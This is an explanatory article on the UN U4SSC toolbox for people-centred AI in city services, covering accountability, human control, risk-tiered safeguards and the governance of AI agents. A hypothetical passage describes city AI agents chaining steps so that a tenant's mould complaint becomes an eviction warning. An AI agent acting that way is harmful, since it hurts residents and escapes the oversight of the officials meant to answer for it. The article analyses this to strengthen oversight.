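# The UN toolbox for keeping people accountable for AI in city services

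## What the UN launched in Barcelona on 4 November 2026

The Toolbox for People-Centred Smart Cities in the AI Era is United Nations guidance for city governments that use artificial intelligence (AI) in public services or are considering it. United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), a UN initiative, launched it in Barcelona on 4 November 2026. Its publishers are UN-Habitat, the UN body for towns and cities, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN body for digital technology. They wrote it for mayors, city managers and policymakers who have to decide where AI would improve a service, what safeguards it needs and when not to use it.

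ITU's press release, *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (2026), opens by presenting the toolbox as the UN's first "system-wide" one, intended to ensure that people, rather than machines, remain accountable for public decisions. The launch date and both parts of this claim need some explanation.

### The date and the venue

The web page of the U4SSC group that developed the toolbox, *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities*, dates the launch to 4 November. ITU's release is datelined "Barcelona, 6 November" and describes the launch as happening "today". A MoveTheNeedle.news article of 9 November, *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026), also gives 4 November. The most likely explanation is that ITU sent out its release two days after the event, and 4 November is the date to use.

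That day fell in the middle of the Smart City Expo World Congress, an annual conference and trade show that ran from 3 to 5 November, according to BUILD UP's event listing, *Smart City Expo World Congress 2026*. U4SSC's launch notice names no venue, but it was very likely the congress. ITU and UN-Habitat ran the first UN Pavilion there with 17 other UN entities. U4SSC says officials and experts came to the pavilion to see new publications and mark the initiative's tenth anniversary. ITU also has a five-year agreement with the organiser that makes U4SSC's annual special session part of the congress programme, as Fira de Barcelona announced in *The agreement harnesses AI to drive sustainable, people-centred urban innovation*. U4SSC launched three other reports at the session on 5 November 2025. The congress is a slightly odd place to publish advice that includes the option of not buying technology,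 because companies go there to show cities their products.

### U4SSC and the bodies behind it

ITU and the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) founded U4SSC in May 2016. Their announcement, available as TelecomTV's *Communique* (2016), gave the initiative the task of advocating public policy that would let digital technology speed the move to "smart sustainable cities". The founders tied this to Goal 11 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, on inclusive, safe, resilient and sustainable cities. U4SSC's *About* still describes the initiative as a platform for encouraging the use of such technology. So the organisation that now advises cities on when to hold back from AI has spent ten years urging them to digitise. This background is relevant to its advice but is no reason to dismiss it, and U4SSC (2021) had already said that it regarded technology as a tool and not as an end in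 itself.

Three bodies coordinate U4SSC today. ITU contributes technical standards, including the one behind U4SSC's indicators of how a city is doing. UNECE, one of the UN's regional commissions, developed the first version of those indicators with ITU in 2015, with help from more than 300 experts. By U4SSC's count, over 500 cities have adopted them. UN-Habitat works on housing, planning and urban development, and in 2019 it wrote a playbook for local governments, *Centering People in Smart Cities*.

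Other UN organisations support the three, though sources differ on how many. The press release, carried by Gibson (2026) on the South African trade site IT-Online as *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities*, gives 19. U4SSC names 19 on its home page but gives the number as 20 in its description of itself. Fira de Barcelona counts 20 besides ITU, and Global Cities Hub's *How cities can influence the global agenda in 2026* gives "more than 20". The three coordinators and the 19 named supporters make 22, so the counts probably differ because they were made on different dates and in different ways. The supporters include UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization, but also the World Meteorological Organization and the UN's staff pension fund. The listed organisations back the initiative but did not necessarily help produce the toolbox.

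The "UN system" means all UN agencies, funds and programmes. A "system-wide" text could be one that the member states voted for, one that the heads of all the agencies adopted together, or one that several agencies produced through a joint initiative on behalf of the rest. U4SSC's account mentions no vote by governments and fits only the last of these. A working group led by Aline Matta of UN-Habitat and Cristina Bueti of ITU wrote the toolbox, drawing on people from UN bodies, cities, universities, companies and civil society. Part of the group's job was to make sure that the text reflects "the common vision of the UN system".

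U4SSC's earlier *Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* (2024) gives an idea of how such groups work. An official of Digital Dubai, the emirate's digital authority, led the drafting. The sub-group leaders included people from the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the telecoms company Turkcell, the IT firm T-Systems and the research firm Gartner. If the toolbox came about in a similar way, its authority is that of informed practitioners working under a UN name. U4SSC had already published principles for AI in cities, so "first" needs to be read narrowly, as referring to the new claim to speak for the UN system as a whole.

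### Guidance, not law

U4SSC calls the toolbox a "reference" for planners and policymakers who are designing smart-city regulations, plans and strategies. Cities can use, adapt or ignore it, because U4SSC neither requires them to adopt it nor penalizes them for departing from it, and none of the three coordinating bodies can legislate for a city. ITU and UN-Habitat invite cities to volunteer as pilots in 2027.

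A recommendation in the toolbox becomes binding only if a body with the authority to do so adopts it. A city council can write it into its rules, a national parliament can put it into law, or a purchasing department can make it a condition of a contract with a software supplier. Until then, people have to hold officials to account through the courts, auditors, ombudsmen and elections they already have. The word "ensure" in the press release therefore overstates what a voluntary text can do by itself.

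### One toolbox, one main report, many companions

UN pages use several names for the toolbox. The press release uses "U4SSC Toolbox for People-Centred Smart Cities in the AI Era", while the working group's page uses "UN People-Centred AI Toolbox" and, in its invitation to pilot cities, "UN Guidelines". These names all refer to a series that U4SSC plans to extend. The working group intends to review the toolbox regularly and wants the pilot cities to help shape the next release.

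The main report, *Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities in the AI Era*, is the document that cities can use now. U4SSC's *Publications* and ITU's *Publications* both describe it as the toolbox's first release. It contains guiding principles, an eight-step cycle for carrying out a project, safeguards that depend on the level of risk, measurement tools, and templates for cities to fill in. U4SSC has scheduled an online session on 17 December 2026 to introduce it.

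U4SSC published companion reports in the same month. Two are about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and can act through other software. One sets out good practices for cities that use agents, and the other sets out a framework for connecting agents across departments. The rest cover urban foresight, AI-based performance indicators, the security of digital public infrastructure, data offices and city data platforms, tourism (two reports), and the assessment of digital transformation, with a separate volume of 100 indicators. U4SSC also published a brochure on its existing indicators, and documents on two cities in the Dominican Republic, Bonao and San Pedro de Macorís.

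### Three everyday uses, and the terms they need

Global Cities Hub (2024), a Geneva organisation that connects cities with the UN, describes a smart city as one that uses new technologies to improve its residents' quality of life and to become more sustainable, resilient and efficient. AI is one of these technologies. An AI system is software that works out from data how to produce an answer, score, ranking or recommendation, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person has written out in full.

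ITU's press release gives three examples of AI already used in city halls: chatbots that answer residents, algorithms that select roads to repair, and software that drives administrative decisions. The last example is vague, but MoveTheNeedle.news gives a concrete case, a system that flags welfare applications. The three uses differ a good deal in where the decision is made and who could answer for it, though in each of them a city acts on something a machine produces.

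In the first example, a shop owner asks the chatbot whether a certain permit is necessary and acts on the reply. No official sees the reply before it goes out, so people can supervise the service only by testing it, reading samples of its conversations and dealing with complaints. Yet the advice goes out in the city's name. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, be judged on it and bear the consequences. Here, the decision someone can answer for is to put the chatbot into service and keep it running.

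For road repairs, the software uses inspection data to rank roads, and an official decides how to spend a limited maintenance budget. As MoveTheNeedle.news points out, this decision also involves public priorities. A badly cracked road with little traffic may deserve a higher rank if it is the only way to a clinic. An official who follows the ranking without knowing what went into it has adopted someone else's priorities, perhaps the supplier's, and will find it hard to explain them to residents whose street came last.

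The benefit system affects individuals directly by flagging some applications for a caseworker to investigate. Some applicants will be flagged despite having done nothing wrong, and they may face questions, delay or suspicion because of a score they never saw. The caseworker is supposed to catch these errors. This is a form of human oversight, which means any arrangement in which a person reviews, supervises or can stop an AI system.

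The term covers both good and bad arrangements. If the caseworker sees only a red mark, has a few minutes for each file and must justify every departure from the system's advice to a superior, there is oversight on paper but very little control. Meaningful human control, which the press release lists among the toolbox's four core rules, is stricter. It requires that the person understand the output well enough to question it and have the time and authority to depart from it. MoveTheNeedle.news adds in its account of the guidance that an approval step offers little protection if the employee cannot assess what the system recommends.

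A city can also have control or accountability without the other. It can name an official to take the blame for whatever the benefit system does, without giving that official any real influence over it. Or it can give a caseworker full freedom to overrule the system but keep no record of who decided what, so that nobody has to answer a resident's complaint. The press release includes both a promise that people stay accountable and a rule that they keep control, so a city that takes the promise seriously has to provide both.

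Doreen Bogdan-Martin, secretary-general of ITU, one of the two issuing bodies, said in the release that the toolbox helps officials turn international standards and principles of responsible AI into guidance "for better public services and lasting trust". Anacláudia Rossbach, executive director of UN-Habitat, the other issuing body, said that AI must help cities respond to their communities, especially people in informal settlements and other underserved areas, and that this means filling gaps in data, protecting human rights and giving residents a real part in decisions. Neither statement, as Gibson reproduces them, deals with who answers for a decision. The press release puts accountability first, but the working group's page lists it as one of several aims, alongside fair access to data and digital services and lifelong education.

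Most people will still have heard of the toolbox through the promise to keep people accountable, and unlike "lasting trust", that is something a city can be held to. The question is whether the guidance gives a city the means to keep a person answerable. The shop owner, the residents of the unrepaired street or the wrongly flagged applicant must be able to find that person, who must be able to explain what happened and must have had the power to decide otherwise.

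## What the toolbox asks a city to do

If the guidance gives a city ways to hold someone accountable, most of them should be in the main report. Three published descriptions cover that report's contents. U4SSC's catalogue entry lists the parts, ITU's press release gives four core rules, and MoveTheNeedle.news describes how the parts connect and what a city should offer its residents. The rules are clear enough to examine closely. The implementation cycle can be described only in outline, because none of the three descriptions lists its eight steps or identifies the official responsible for each.

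ITU's four rules tell a city to start from a problem it needs to solve and not from a product, to keep "meaningful human control" over public decisions, to tighten safeguards as a system's possible effects grow, and to accept that turning an AI system down can be the responsible choice. ITU doesn't require any documents to show that a city has followed them. But rules are hard to enforce without records, and it is fairly easy to work out what an auditor would want to see for each one.

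### Begin with the urban problem

According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the guidance is that cities should define the public problem before they choose a technology. They should also work out whom the project might help or hurt, and make someone responsible for it at every stage. A city breaks the first of these rules when it buys a product and then looks for a use for it.

An official who follows this advice has to write down what is going wrong, for whom and how badly, without mentioning AI. For example, the official could write "Shop owners wait nine days for an answer about permits", but not "Residents need a chatbot". The statement about permits leaves open the possibility that the city needs a clearer form or two more clerks. In its 2023 procurement guidelines, U4SSC similarly told officials to concentrate on users and on whatever gets in the way of meeting their needs.

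The auditor would look for a short, dated problem statement that includes a figure for the service's current performance and a list of the alternatives officials considered. The statement should predate the first supplier contract, because officials could write a later one to justify almost any purchase. They will also need the figure later, because they can't tell whether the chatbot helped unless someone measured how long shop owners waited before it arrived.

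Averages tend to hide who could be harmed, so a city needs to consider that question separately. A chatbot may shorten the typical wait while giving worse advice to owners who write in a second language. Software that depends on city data may also perform worst in the informal settlements that UN-Habitat's director singled out at the launch, because cities have the least data there.

### Keep public decisions under meaningful human control

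ITU's French press release, *Un nouveau guide de l'ONU insiste sur la nécessité d'un contrôle humain* (2026), has a more modest headline than the English version. The headline says only that the guide stresses the need for human control, although the text below it still mentions a guarantee.

ITU's release does not define "meaningful". The three conditions of understanding, time and authority come from MoveTheNeedle.news, which does not attribute them to the UN. They are a sensible reading of the term, and a city could adopt them now, but they are not necessarily the UN's official test.

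The right arrangement depends on the task, according to the same article. A planning officer can read an AI-generated summary of an application and then decide. A traffic controller can't approve every change an adaptive signal makes, so the controller watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong. For each system, a manager therefore has to settle who decides and when, train that person, give them written authority to depart from the output, and leave them enough time to use that authority.

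The planning officer's record would log what the system recommended, what the officer decided and the reason for any difference. Suppose a caseworker handles 2,000 flagged benefit files in a year and never disagrees with the software. Either the software is remarkably good or the caseworker has stopped checking. A manager can't tell which from the log alone, but it is grounds to have someone else review fifty of the files. The traffic controller instead needs a record of interventions and of drills in which staff practise taking over.

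The rule covers "public decisions", which a city could read narrowly to exclude its chatbot, arguing that an answer to a shop owner is not a decision. The safer reading is that the rule covers the decisions to launch the chatbot and keep it running.

The toolbox is also in some tension with a guide to "autonomous cities" that U4SSC published in July 2026, four months before the launch. U4SSC describes these cities as "increasingly managing services with minimal human intervention". The guide also calls for human oversight and strong governance, so the two publications don't flatly contradict each other. But the guide is more favorable to taking people out of routine operations, and a mayor who reads both will have to decide which operations count as routine.

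### Apply stronger safeguards as the possible impact grows

MoveTheNeedle.news calls this a "traffic light" approach, with light safeguards for drafting and transcription and much stricter ones where legal rights, public safety or essential services are at stake. Someone has to classify each system before it goes live, and again when its use changes. A library chatbot that gives opening hours poses little risk. If the library later lets it answer questions about rent support, the old classification no longer applies, even if the software is the same.

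The record here is a signed classification with reasons and a date for the next review. Who signs it matters because the department that wants the system has an incentive to rate the risk low, since a low rating means less work and an earlier launch. Barcelona has dealt with this by giving the job to its AI Technical Office. Under the city's protocol, as Vidal D'Oleo (2025) describes it, the office evaluates the algorithms that the municipality uses and issues a report with a risk assessment, and the next steps depend on the level of risk it finds.

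### Accept that not using AI can be the responsible choice

This rule covers both turning down a system before the city has bought it and switching one off after staff have reorganised their work around it. The first costs little, while the second is expensive and embarrassing, and somebody will have to explain the wasted money. ITU includes both, since one of its questions for a project is when the city should change course or stop.

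A city has a real choice about using an AI system only if someone with the power to refuse it makes a decision before the city signs the main contract. Once the system is running, the city also needs a working alternative to fall back on. The city should file written refusals, with reasons, alongside approvals, if only because the next supplier may offer much the same product a year later.

The weakness in ITU's rule is the word "can", which allows a city to say no but does not require it to for any use. The AI Now Institute's *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* argues instead that local governments should avoid AI and algorithmic decision systems, especially for critical decisions about people's lives and livelihoods. The institute, a US research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, reasons that harm persists even when agencies follow the best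 available mitigation techniques, and that some of the resulting decisions are impossible to put right afterwards.

That last point is serious for the UN approach, which relies heavily on monitoring and correction. Correcting the software later does not help a family that has already lost its home because of a wrong score. But a blanket default against AI would also apply to systems that only help a road engineer sort photographs. U4SSC's case-by-case approach handles those systems better, provided someone in the city is willing to refuse the dangerous ones.

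### The eight-step cycle, the templates and the measures

According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the cycle connects early choices (what the problem is, who is affected and who is responsible) with design, deployment, measurement and adaptation. This account gives the general order but does not list the eight steps. UN-Habitat (2022) divided the life of an AI system into five phases: framing, design, implementation, deployment and maintenance. Both the cycle and these phases begin well before anyone writes or buys software and continue after it is in use.

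The connections between the eight steps matter more than their number, and a project team that treats the steps as a checklist could complete them all and miss those connections. Measurement depends on the problem statement, which records what the city wanted to improve. Adaptation depends on measurement and on the contract, because a city that has not secured the right to change or leave a system will not be able to do much when it learns that the system is failing.

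U4SSC says that the main report includes practical templates but does not say what they cover. It says the templates in the companion report on good practices for AI agents cover accountability, human oversight, procurement, cybersecurity and inclusion. Templates are useful for accountability because an empty box marked "responsible official" is easier to notice than a sentence missing from a memo. However, naming an official in the box does not give that person any power over the system.

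The main report doesn't describe its measurement tools either, but two companion reports show the kind of measurement U4SSC has in mind. Its guide to assessing digital transformation uses a three-stage framework of indicators and looks at a city's capabilities, use and outcomes. A separate volume gives definitions, calculation methods, advice on interpretation and suggested data sources for 100 indicators. A city could use these to find out whether more people use a digital service and whether it improves their lives.

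Citywide indicators are too coarse to show whether a caseworker can overrule a particular system. To find out, a city would need to track how often staff depart from the system's output, how long they spend on each file, and how many complaints lead to a changed decision. A benefits office could collect all three figures from records it should already be keeping.

### Contact points and complaints

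MoveTheNeedle.news reports that, to help residents when something goes wrong, the toolbox recommends that cities provide human points of contact, non-digital or assisted channels for essential services, and a way for complaints to reach someone with the authority to act.

Each of these conditions deals with a different failure. A human contact helps the shop owner whose question the chatbot keeps misunderstanding. A counter, a telephone line or a helper at the library serves people who cannot use the digital service. The condition about authority is the most demanding, since it requires somebody in the chain to be able to reopen a case. Even a friendly, prompt call centre is useless to a wrongly flagged applicant if its staff can only read out the status of the file.

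A non-digital channel does not necessarily let people avoid the algorithm. An applicant who fills in a paper form at the counter may still receive a risk score once a clerk types in the answers. The AI Now Institute asks for more, including a notice before the decision that gives people the right to opt out of the AI system, and rights to a timely appeal and to have a decision remedied. The UN recommendation, as reported, comes close to the right to a remedy by including a person with authority to act, but it has neither an opt-out nor a time limit.

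Residents also have to know where to complain. Barcelona's protocol provides for a public contact point for each registered algorithm, according to Vidal D'Oleo. That is better than a general address for the whole city, because nobody has to work out which department runs the parking system before handling a complaint about it.

### Missing names, dates and tests

The published descriptions leave many details to each city. Cities should assign responsibility throughout a project, but the descriptions do not specify who assigns it or who is responsible if nobody does. Cities should also monitor their systems and make sure complaints reach someone with authority, but the descriptions do not specify how often to monitor or how soon that person must reply. The only deadline on the working group's page is 31 March 2027, for cities to send U4SSC feedback or express interest in becoming pilots.

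Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. A text for cities of all sizes cannot require the head of the data office to sign the risk classification, because many towns have no data office. There is less reason to be vague about deadlines and tests, where U4SSC could offer defaults that cities can change, such as a reply within twenty working days or a yearly review of every high-risk system. The templates are a natural place for such defaults.

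The lack of a test for meaningful control is the most serious of these gaps, since a city could declare that its officials are in control and there would be no agreed basis for disputing it. U4SSC already checks some of the data that cities submit. It published verification reports for Bonao and San Pedro de Macorís, the two Dominican cities in its November series, on whether their data for its performance indicators met the requirements of its collection method. For a comparable check on oversight, U4SSC might ask for a sample of decisions and the officials' stated reasons for them. This would be slower and more intrusive than checking statistics, and cities might not volunteer for it.

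### An illustration: ranking road repairs

The example below shows how a city might fill these gaps for software that ranks road repairs, one of ITU's three everyday uses. The city, its figures and its procedures are invented.

The city has 300 damaged streets and money to repair 40 this year. It begins by identifying the problem. Dangerous potholes stay open for 70 days on average, and some districts wait much longer than others. The roads department considers hiring more inspectors, simplifying its contracts with repair crews, and buying software. It chooses a one-year trial of the software because inspectors reach each street only once every three years.

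The system has two parts, which the city insists on keeping separate. An AI model uses photographs taken from a survey vehicle to give each street a damage score from 0 to 100. An ordinary formula then combines this score with scores for traffic and access, meaning how much people depend on the street to reach a clinic, a school or a bus stop. The supplier had offered a single model trained on the city's past repair decisions. The department rejected it because it would have carried forward earlier officials' priorities, and nobody could have identified those priorities from the model.

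The city sets its priorities in the weights of the formula. Take two streets, a busy avenue and a quiet lane that is the only way to a clinic:

| Street | Damage | Traffic | Access | Score if damage and traffic each count for half | Score if damage counts for 50%, traffic 20%, access 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avenue | 60 | 90 | 10 | 75 | 51 |
| Clinic lane | 80 | 10 | 100 | 45 | 72 |

Both versions use the same photographs and damage scores. The order of the two streets changes because someone decided how much access to a clinic should count. No engineer or supplier has a mandate to decide that, so the council votes on the weights in public once a year. It chooses the version that includes access.

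The engineer has to check the facts that go into the formula. She needs to see the photographs, their dates, and the three scores behind every total. Suppose the model has mistaken tree shadows in the clinic lane for cracks, and the true damage score is 35. The lane's total then falls from 72 to 49.5, just below the avenue's. She also has to look for streets missing from the ranking, such as alleys too narrow for the survey vehicle, since a street without photographs has no score.

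The department has to plan time for this. If she checks the 40 streets on the list and the 20 just below it, at 15 minutes each, she needs 15 hours, or about two working days. A manager who gives her only an afternoon is in effect deciding that she will accept most of the ranking unchecked.

The head of the roads department signs the final list and is accountable for the choice of streets. She can move any street up or down, and adds a sentence of explanation whenever she does. The council is accountable for the weights. The contract requires the supplier to disclose how each score was produced and to give notice before changing the model.

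A resident whose street ranked 52nd can phone, write, or ask at the district office. If he says the damage is worse than the score suggests, the complaint goes to the engineer, who can order an inspection and must reply within 15 working days. If he thinks traffic should count for more, the engineer cannot change the weights, so she tells him when the council will next vote on them. Without this division of responsibility, the engineer would probably end up defending political choices she did not make, while the council blamed the software.

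The department also writes down in advance when it will stop using the software. Every quarter, inspectors visit 30 streets chosen at random. If the model's damage score is more than 20 points off on more than six of them, two quarters in a row, the head of department suspends the ranking. She can do this alone, but only the council can reinstate it. If potholes still stay open for about 70 days at the end of the trial, as they did before it, or the neglected districts still wait longest, the city drops the software even if the damage scores are accurate, because the trial was meant to shorten those waits. During the trial, the city has to keep enough inspectors to do the checks and to take over if the ranking stops, so it cannot count their salaries as a saving.

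## How safeguards rise with the stakes, and what is asked of AI agents

The imaginary roads department used inspections, a public vote and a written rule for switching its software off. Doing all this for a program that types up minutes would waste staff time, so the toolbox lets safeguards increase with the harm a system could do. MoveTheNeedle.news attributes the name "traffic light" to the toolbox, but neither U4SSC's summary of the main report nor ITU's press release uses it.

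### What puts a use in each colour

Safeguards are lightest for drafting and transcription, and strictest where rights, safety or essential services are at stake. MoveTheNeedle.news gives allocating housing, managing welfare benefits and running critical infrastructure as examples of these high-stakes uses.

The article does not match these uses to colours, so the meaning of red is unclear. It could mean "stop", as on a street, or "proceed under strict conditions". The article recommends protections for the highest-impact uses, which would be pointless if the city had already ruled them out, so those uses must be amber if red means "stop". A city would do better to reserve one colour for systems it refuses. Otherwise a department can get any system approved by doing enough paperwork, and the procedure leaves out ITU's rule that a city may decide against AI. In the examples below, green means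 light safeguards, amber means the city may go ahead only after strict checks, and red means it does not go ahead.

MoveTheNeedle.news lists three protections for high-impact uses. The first is a human rights impact assessment, a written study of whom a system could harm and how to prevent that, which the city completes before using the system. The second is an independent review by people who did not build, buy or run the system and who can test it on past cases. The third is consultation with the groups affected, who often know things that assessors and reviewers don't. For instance, tenants' groups may know that people in temporary accommodation often miss letters, so software that counts an unanswered letter as a refused offer will push them down the housing list. The article calls this consultation "mandatory", but the toolbox is voluntary, so consultation is mandatory only if a city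 makes it so. The same is true of the toolbox's colours, whereas the risk classes in EU law are legally binding.

The article doesn't identify who assigns the colour. The department that will use the system knows most about it and should propose one. An office with no stake in the purchase should then confirm it, much as Barcelona's AI office evaluates the algorithms of other departments. That office also needs to review a sample of the systems marked green, or it will miss risky ones that a department has misjudged.

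### Four uses, from meeting notes to housing

To judge the stakes of an AI use, an official has to ask what the output changes for a resident and whether that affects a right, someone's safety or an essential service. It also helps to ask who would notice a mistake in time to correct it. The article doesn't include that question, but the answer often differs between uses that otherwise look alike.

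Transcribing a staff meeting is green. The output is a draft of the minutes, and people who attended can spot errors when it is circulated. The city should tell participants that software is recording them, find out where the supplier stores the audio, and have someone read the draft.

A chatbot for library hours is also green, though residents see its answers directly. If it gives the wrong closing time, someone makes a wasted trip. The chatbot can link to the official timetable, and a librarian can test it whenever the hours change.

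A chatbot on benefit eligibility is amber, because an essential service is at stake and mistakes are hard to notice. If the chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she earns too much for rent support, she will probably not apply. She then has no refusal to appeal, and the mistake doesn't show up in the city's complaint figures. She could spot the error only if she already knew the rules, a problem that New York ran into with its chatbot for businesses. Besides the three protections, staff could test the chatbot every week on invented cases with known answers. The city could also require the chatbot to give a caseworker's number whenever it tells someone that they don't qualify.

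Software that allocates housing is rated amber if it ranks applicants for an official who decides, and red if it allocates flats by itself. Housing is scarce, so wrongly giving a flat to one family deprives another, which may never find out. The city can't easily undo the mistake once somebody lives in the flat. The assessment, review and consultation should all come before the city signs a contract, and the official needs to see why each applicant has a particular rank. If the reviewers find that the software consistently ranks one group too low and the supplier can't fix it, the rating changes to red.

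Two cases in Cities Today's *How European cities are making AI work for people* fit these colours, although neither city uses them. The Hague rejected AI for classifying job applicants because it considered the risk of bias too high, which corresponds to a red light. It continues to explore AI for service delivery. In Riga, AI helps prepare evidence in traffic control, and a police inspector makes the final decision on penalties. This arrangement is amber, and it protects drivers only if the inspector has a real chance to question the evidence.

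### How the same program changes colour

Suppose the city's homelessness service starts using the transcription software for interviews. An applicant says "I can't go back to my flat", and the software writes "I can go back to my flat". Two days later, the caseworker who decides on emergency accommodation reads only the transcript. The software makes no more mistakes than it did in staff meetings, but this use is amber, not green. An error can now leave someone without a place to sleep, and the applicant, who could have spotted it, never sees the transcript.

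Two inexpensive changes would remove much of the danger. The interviewer could read the key facts back to the applicant before she leaves, and the service could keep the recording until the appeal deadline has passed.

A change like this is easy to miss because the city's licence already covers every department, so no purchase triggers a new check. The city should therefore assign colours to uses rather than products, and keep a separate entry for each department that uses the software.

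### Why AI agents strain the scheme

The city can give a colour to a transcription program because someone can describe its task beforehand. An AI agent works out many of its steps only after it receives a goal, so nobody can list them all in advance. Global Cities Hub's *Discussing Agentic AI for Cities on World Cities Day*, an account of a U4SSC meeting in October 2025, describes agents as "acting without direct human input" and making real-time decisions about traffic, energy use and public safety. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *The Agentic City*, a framework from Harvard, agents do work that is more clerical, such as helping with permits, routing service requests across agencies and guiding residents through complicated procedures from start to finish.

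Suppose a tenant writes to the city about mould in her city-owned flat. An agent reads the message, opens a repair request, looks up her tenancy to confirm the address and books an inspector. It also finds two months of unpaid rent in the tenancy record, so it alerts the agent that handles arrears. That agent sends her a formal warning, the first step towards eviction. An official who looked at each step separately might have marked all but the last green. The harm comes from the sequence, which the agents put together after the city had assigned the colours.

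It is also hard to find anyone who is accountable for the result. The repairs manager is responsible for the booking and the finance manager for the warning, but neither decided that a complaint about mould should lead to a letter about rent.

AI agents can act far too fast for a person to approve every step. *SORA-ATMAS* (2025), which describes a research system for governing city agents, reports a test in which three agents handled between 13.8 and 17.2 requests a second. Even at the lower rate, a city would need 138 officials working at once to keep up if each spent only ten seconds on a request. The test measured how much the system could process, and a real city might send it far fewer requests, many of them trivial. But the gap is too large to close by hiring more reviewers.

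In *SORA-ATMAS*, software does the checking instead, with a delay of less than a tenth of a second. One rule allows agents to reroute traffic only under validated weather conditions. Automatic checks can keep an agent within limits, and the person who set those limits can answer for them. However, the checks catch only the problems that the people who wrote them thought of, and a rule about weather would not have helped the tenant.

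So the city also has to choose the steps at which an agent must stop and wait for a person. These include sending anything with legal effect, cancelling a service, and passing personal data to another department for a new purpose. With these stops in place, the agent could still have booked the inspector within seconds, and an official would have seen the alert about the rent before it reached the arrears team.

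### The two companion reports on agents

*Good practices for city AI agents* is for city leaders who want to know where agents can provide public value and how to deploy them responsibly. U4SSC says it has four risk tiers, 18 areas of good practice, and templates on accountability, human oversight and other subjects. The aim is services that "remain answerable to people".

U4SSC's description doesn't name the tiers or explain how they relate to the traffic light. Four tiers can't match three colours one to one, and the two scales may not even measure the same thing. The colours depend on what is at stake for residents. A sensible set of tiers for agents would also consider what the agent can do, such as whether it can only read records or can also change them, spend money and write to people. An agent that books meeting rooms has a harmless purpose, but it needs strong safeguards if its login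 opens every official's mailbox. Until U4SSC explains how the scales are connected, a city that uses both should apply the stricter result.

*An urban federated agentic AI framework* covers agents that work across departments and partner organisations. "Federated" means that the organisations connect their agents without merging their systems. The framework consists of shared rules, a layered architecture and example scenarios. U4SSC says it lets organisations coordinate services "while retaining control of their systems, data and responsibilities". A layered architecture separates functions such as exchanging messages, checking permissions and carrying out tasks, so a department can replace its own agent without rebuilding its connections to the others.

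This would give the tenant some protection. The shared rules could forbid the repairs agent from passing on what it learned about her rent, and the finance department could set its own agent to reject such alerts. The framework's approach to responsibility is less reassuring, because if every department keeps its own responsibilities, each can show that its agent followed the rules while nobody answers to the tenant for the combined result. One solution is for the city's shared rules to make the department that receives a request responsible for the whole case until it is closed, including what other departments' agents do with it.

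### The Urban Institute's playbook

In August 2026, the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, published *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide to AI agents for state and local agencies. The playbook gives four principles: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail.

The playbook is narrower and more technical than the toolbox. Cressman writes for people who build agents that non-experts will use, such as a chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits. The playbook also covers programmers who assemble ready-made agents into a new workflow, but not organisations that buy a general AI tool for all their staff. A mayor's office could use the toolbox to decide whether the city should have a benefits chatbot, and the developers could then use the playbook to build it.

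The principles on purpose, oversight and risk overlap with three of the UN's four rules. The audit trail has no counterpart in those rules, but it may be the most useful principle for agents. Without a record of what each agent read, which software it used and which rule let it continue, the repairs manager couldn't explain to the tenant how a complaint about mould became a rent warning. The record also has to be accessible, as Cressman's wording requires, because the caseworker who answers the phone can't use a record that only the supplier's engineers can read. An audit trail also helps with risks that nobody knew about in advance, which a principle about "known risks" doesn't cover.

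The UN has a rule about deciding not to build an agent, but none of the playbook's four principles covers that decision. PeerTA's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, a summary of the playbook on a US federal site for welfare agencies, comes closer by recommending that agency leaders use the playbook to think through where AI may improve operations and where human review remains essential.

Cressman admits that the recommendations are "goals to strive for" and that small teams or early projects may not be able to meet them all. Such teams should start with what matters most for their agent's risks, write down what they have and haven't addressed and why, and plan how to close the gaps. Cities could do the same with the toolbox. If a city writes "no independent review, because we could not afford one", residents and auditors can challenge that reason instead of guessing why a box in the template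 is empty.

### The toolbox and the guide to autonomous cities

U4SSC's work on agents is closely connected to its work on autonomous cities. In *Thematic Group on Artificial intelligence in cities*, Ben Dhaou (2025) introduced a working group on agents to complement the existing group on autonomous cities. Its tasks included designing ways for agents to communicate, setting rules for how they use tools and city data, and checking that they are stable, transparent and safe. It also aimed to use agents to "accelerate" cities' transformation. Okan Geray of Digital Dubai leads the agents group and led the autonomous cities group, according to U4SSC's *Artificial intelligence in cities*. He also chairs U4SSC and wrote the July 2026 guide to autonomous cities.

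The phrase "minimal human intervention" comes from the description of the guide in U4SSC's catalogue, which also appears on the page for ITU's *Autonomous cities and AI* (2026). The guide itself is more cautious. Geray (2026), in *Autonomous cities and AI*, writes of "limited direct human intervention" and explains that an autonomous city is not a city without human governance. He distinguishes four levels of autonomy:

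| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Advises, recommends or processes data | Review the output, decide and act |
| Human-on-the-loop | Acts by itself within tight limits | Watch continuously and step in when necessary |
| Human-in-command | Takes individual actions by itself | Set the objectives, rules and limits |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Decides and acts independently | Test and regulate the system beforehand, but cannot override it while it operates |

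For each system, officials answer nine questions about how it perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and learns, and score each ability from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully autonomous). They also score 20 general factors, including lawfulness, fairness, risk and human intervention. A city can then average the autonomy scores of its systems. Geray warns that a high score is not automatically desirable and that an average can hide weak governance in a critical area. For example, a city with three systems at level 1 and one at level 4 has a low average of 1.75, even though nobody can override the fourth system while it runs.

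Geray attaches several conditions to autonomy. A city cannot fully delegate decision-making authority to automated systems, and human oversight should be proportionate to risk and impact. Systems need clear provisions for human override, and cities must address people's right to contest or appeal decisions that affect them. Agents in particular need constraints, monitoring, accountability and a way to pass problems up to a person. When a city sets an autonomy target for each function, it should not assume that the highest level is best. These conditions fit the toolbox well, although the guide's method leans towards more autonomy. One of its four steps is to "enhance the extent of autonomy", and none is devoted to reducing it.

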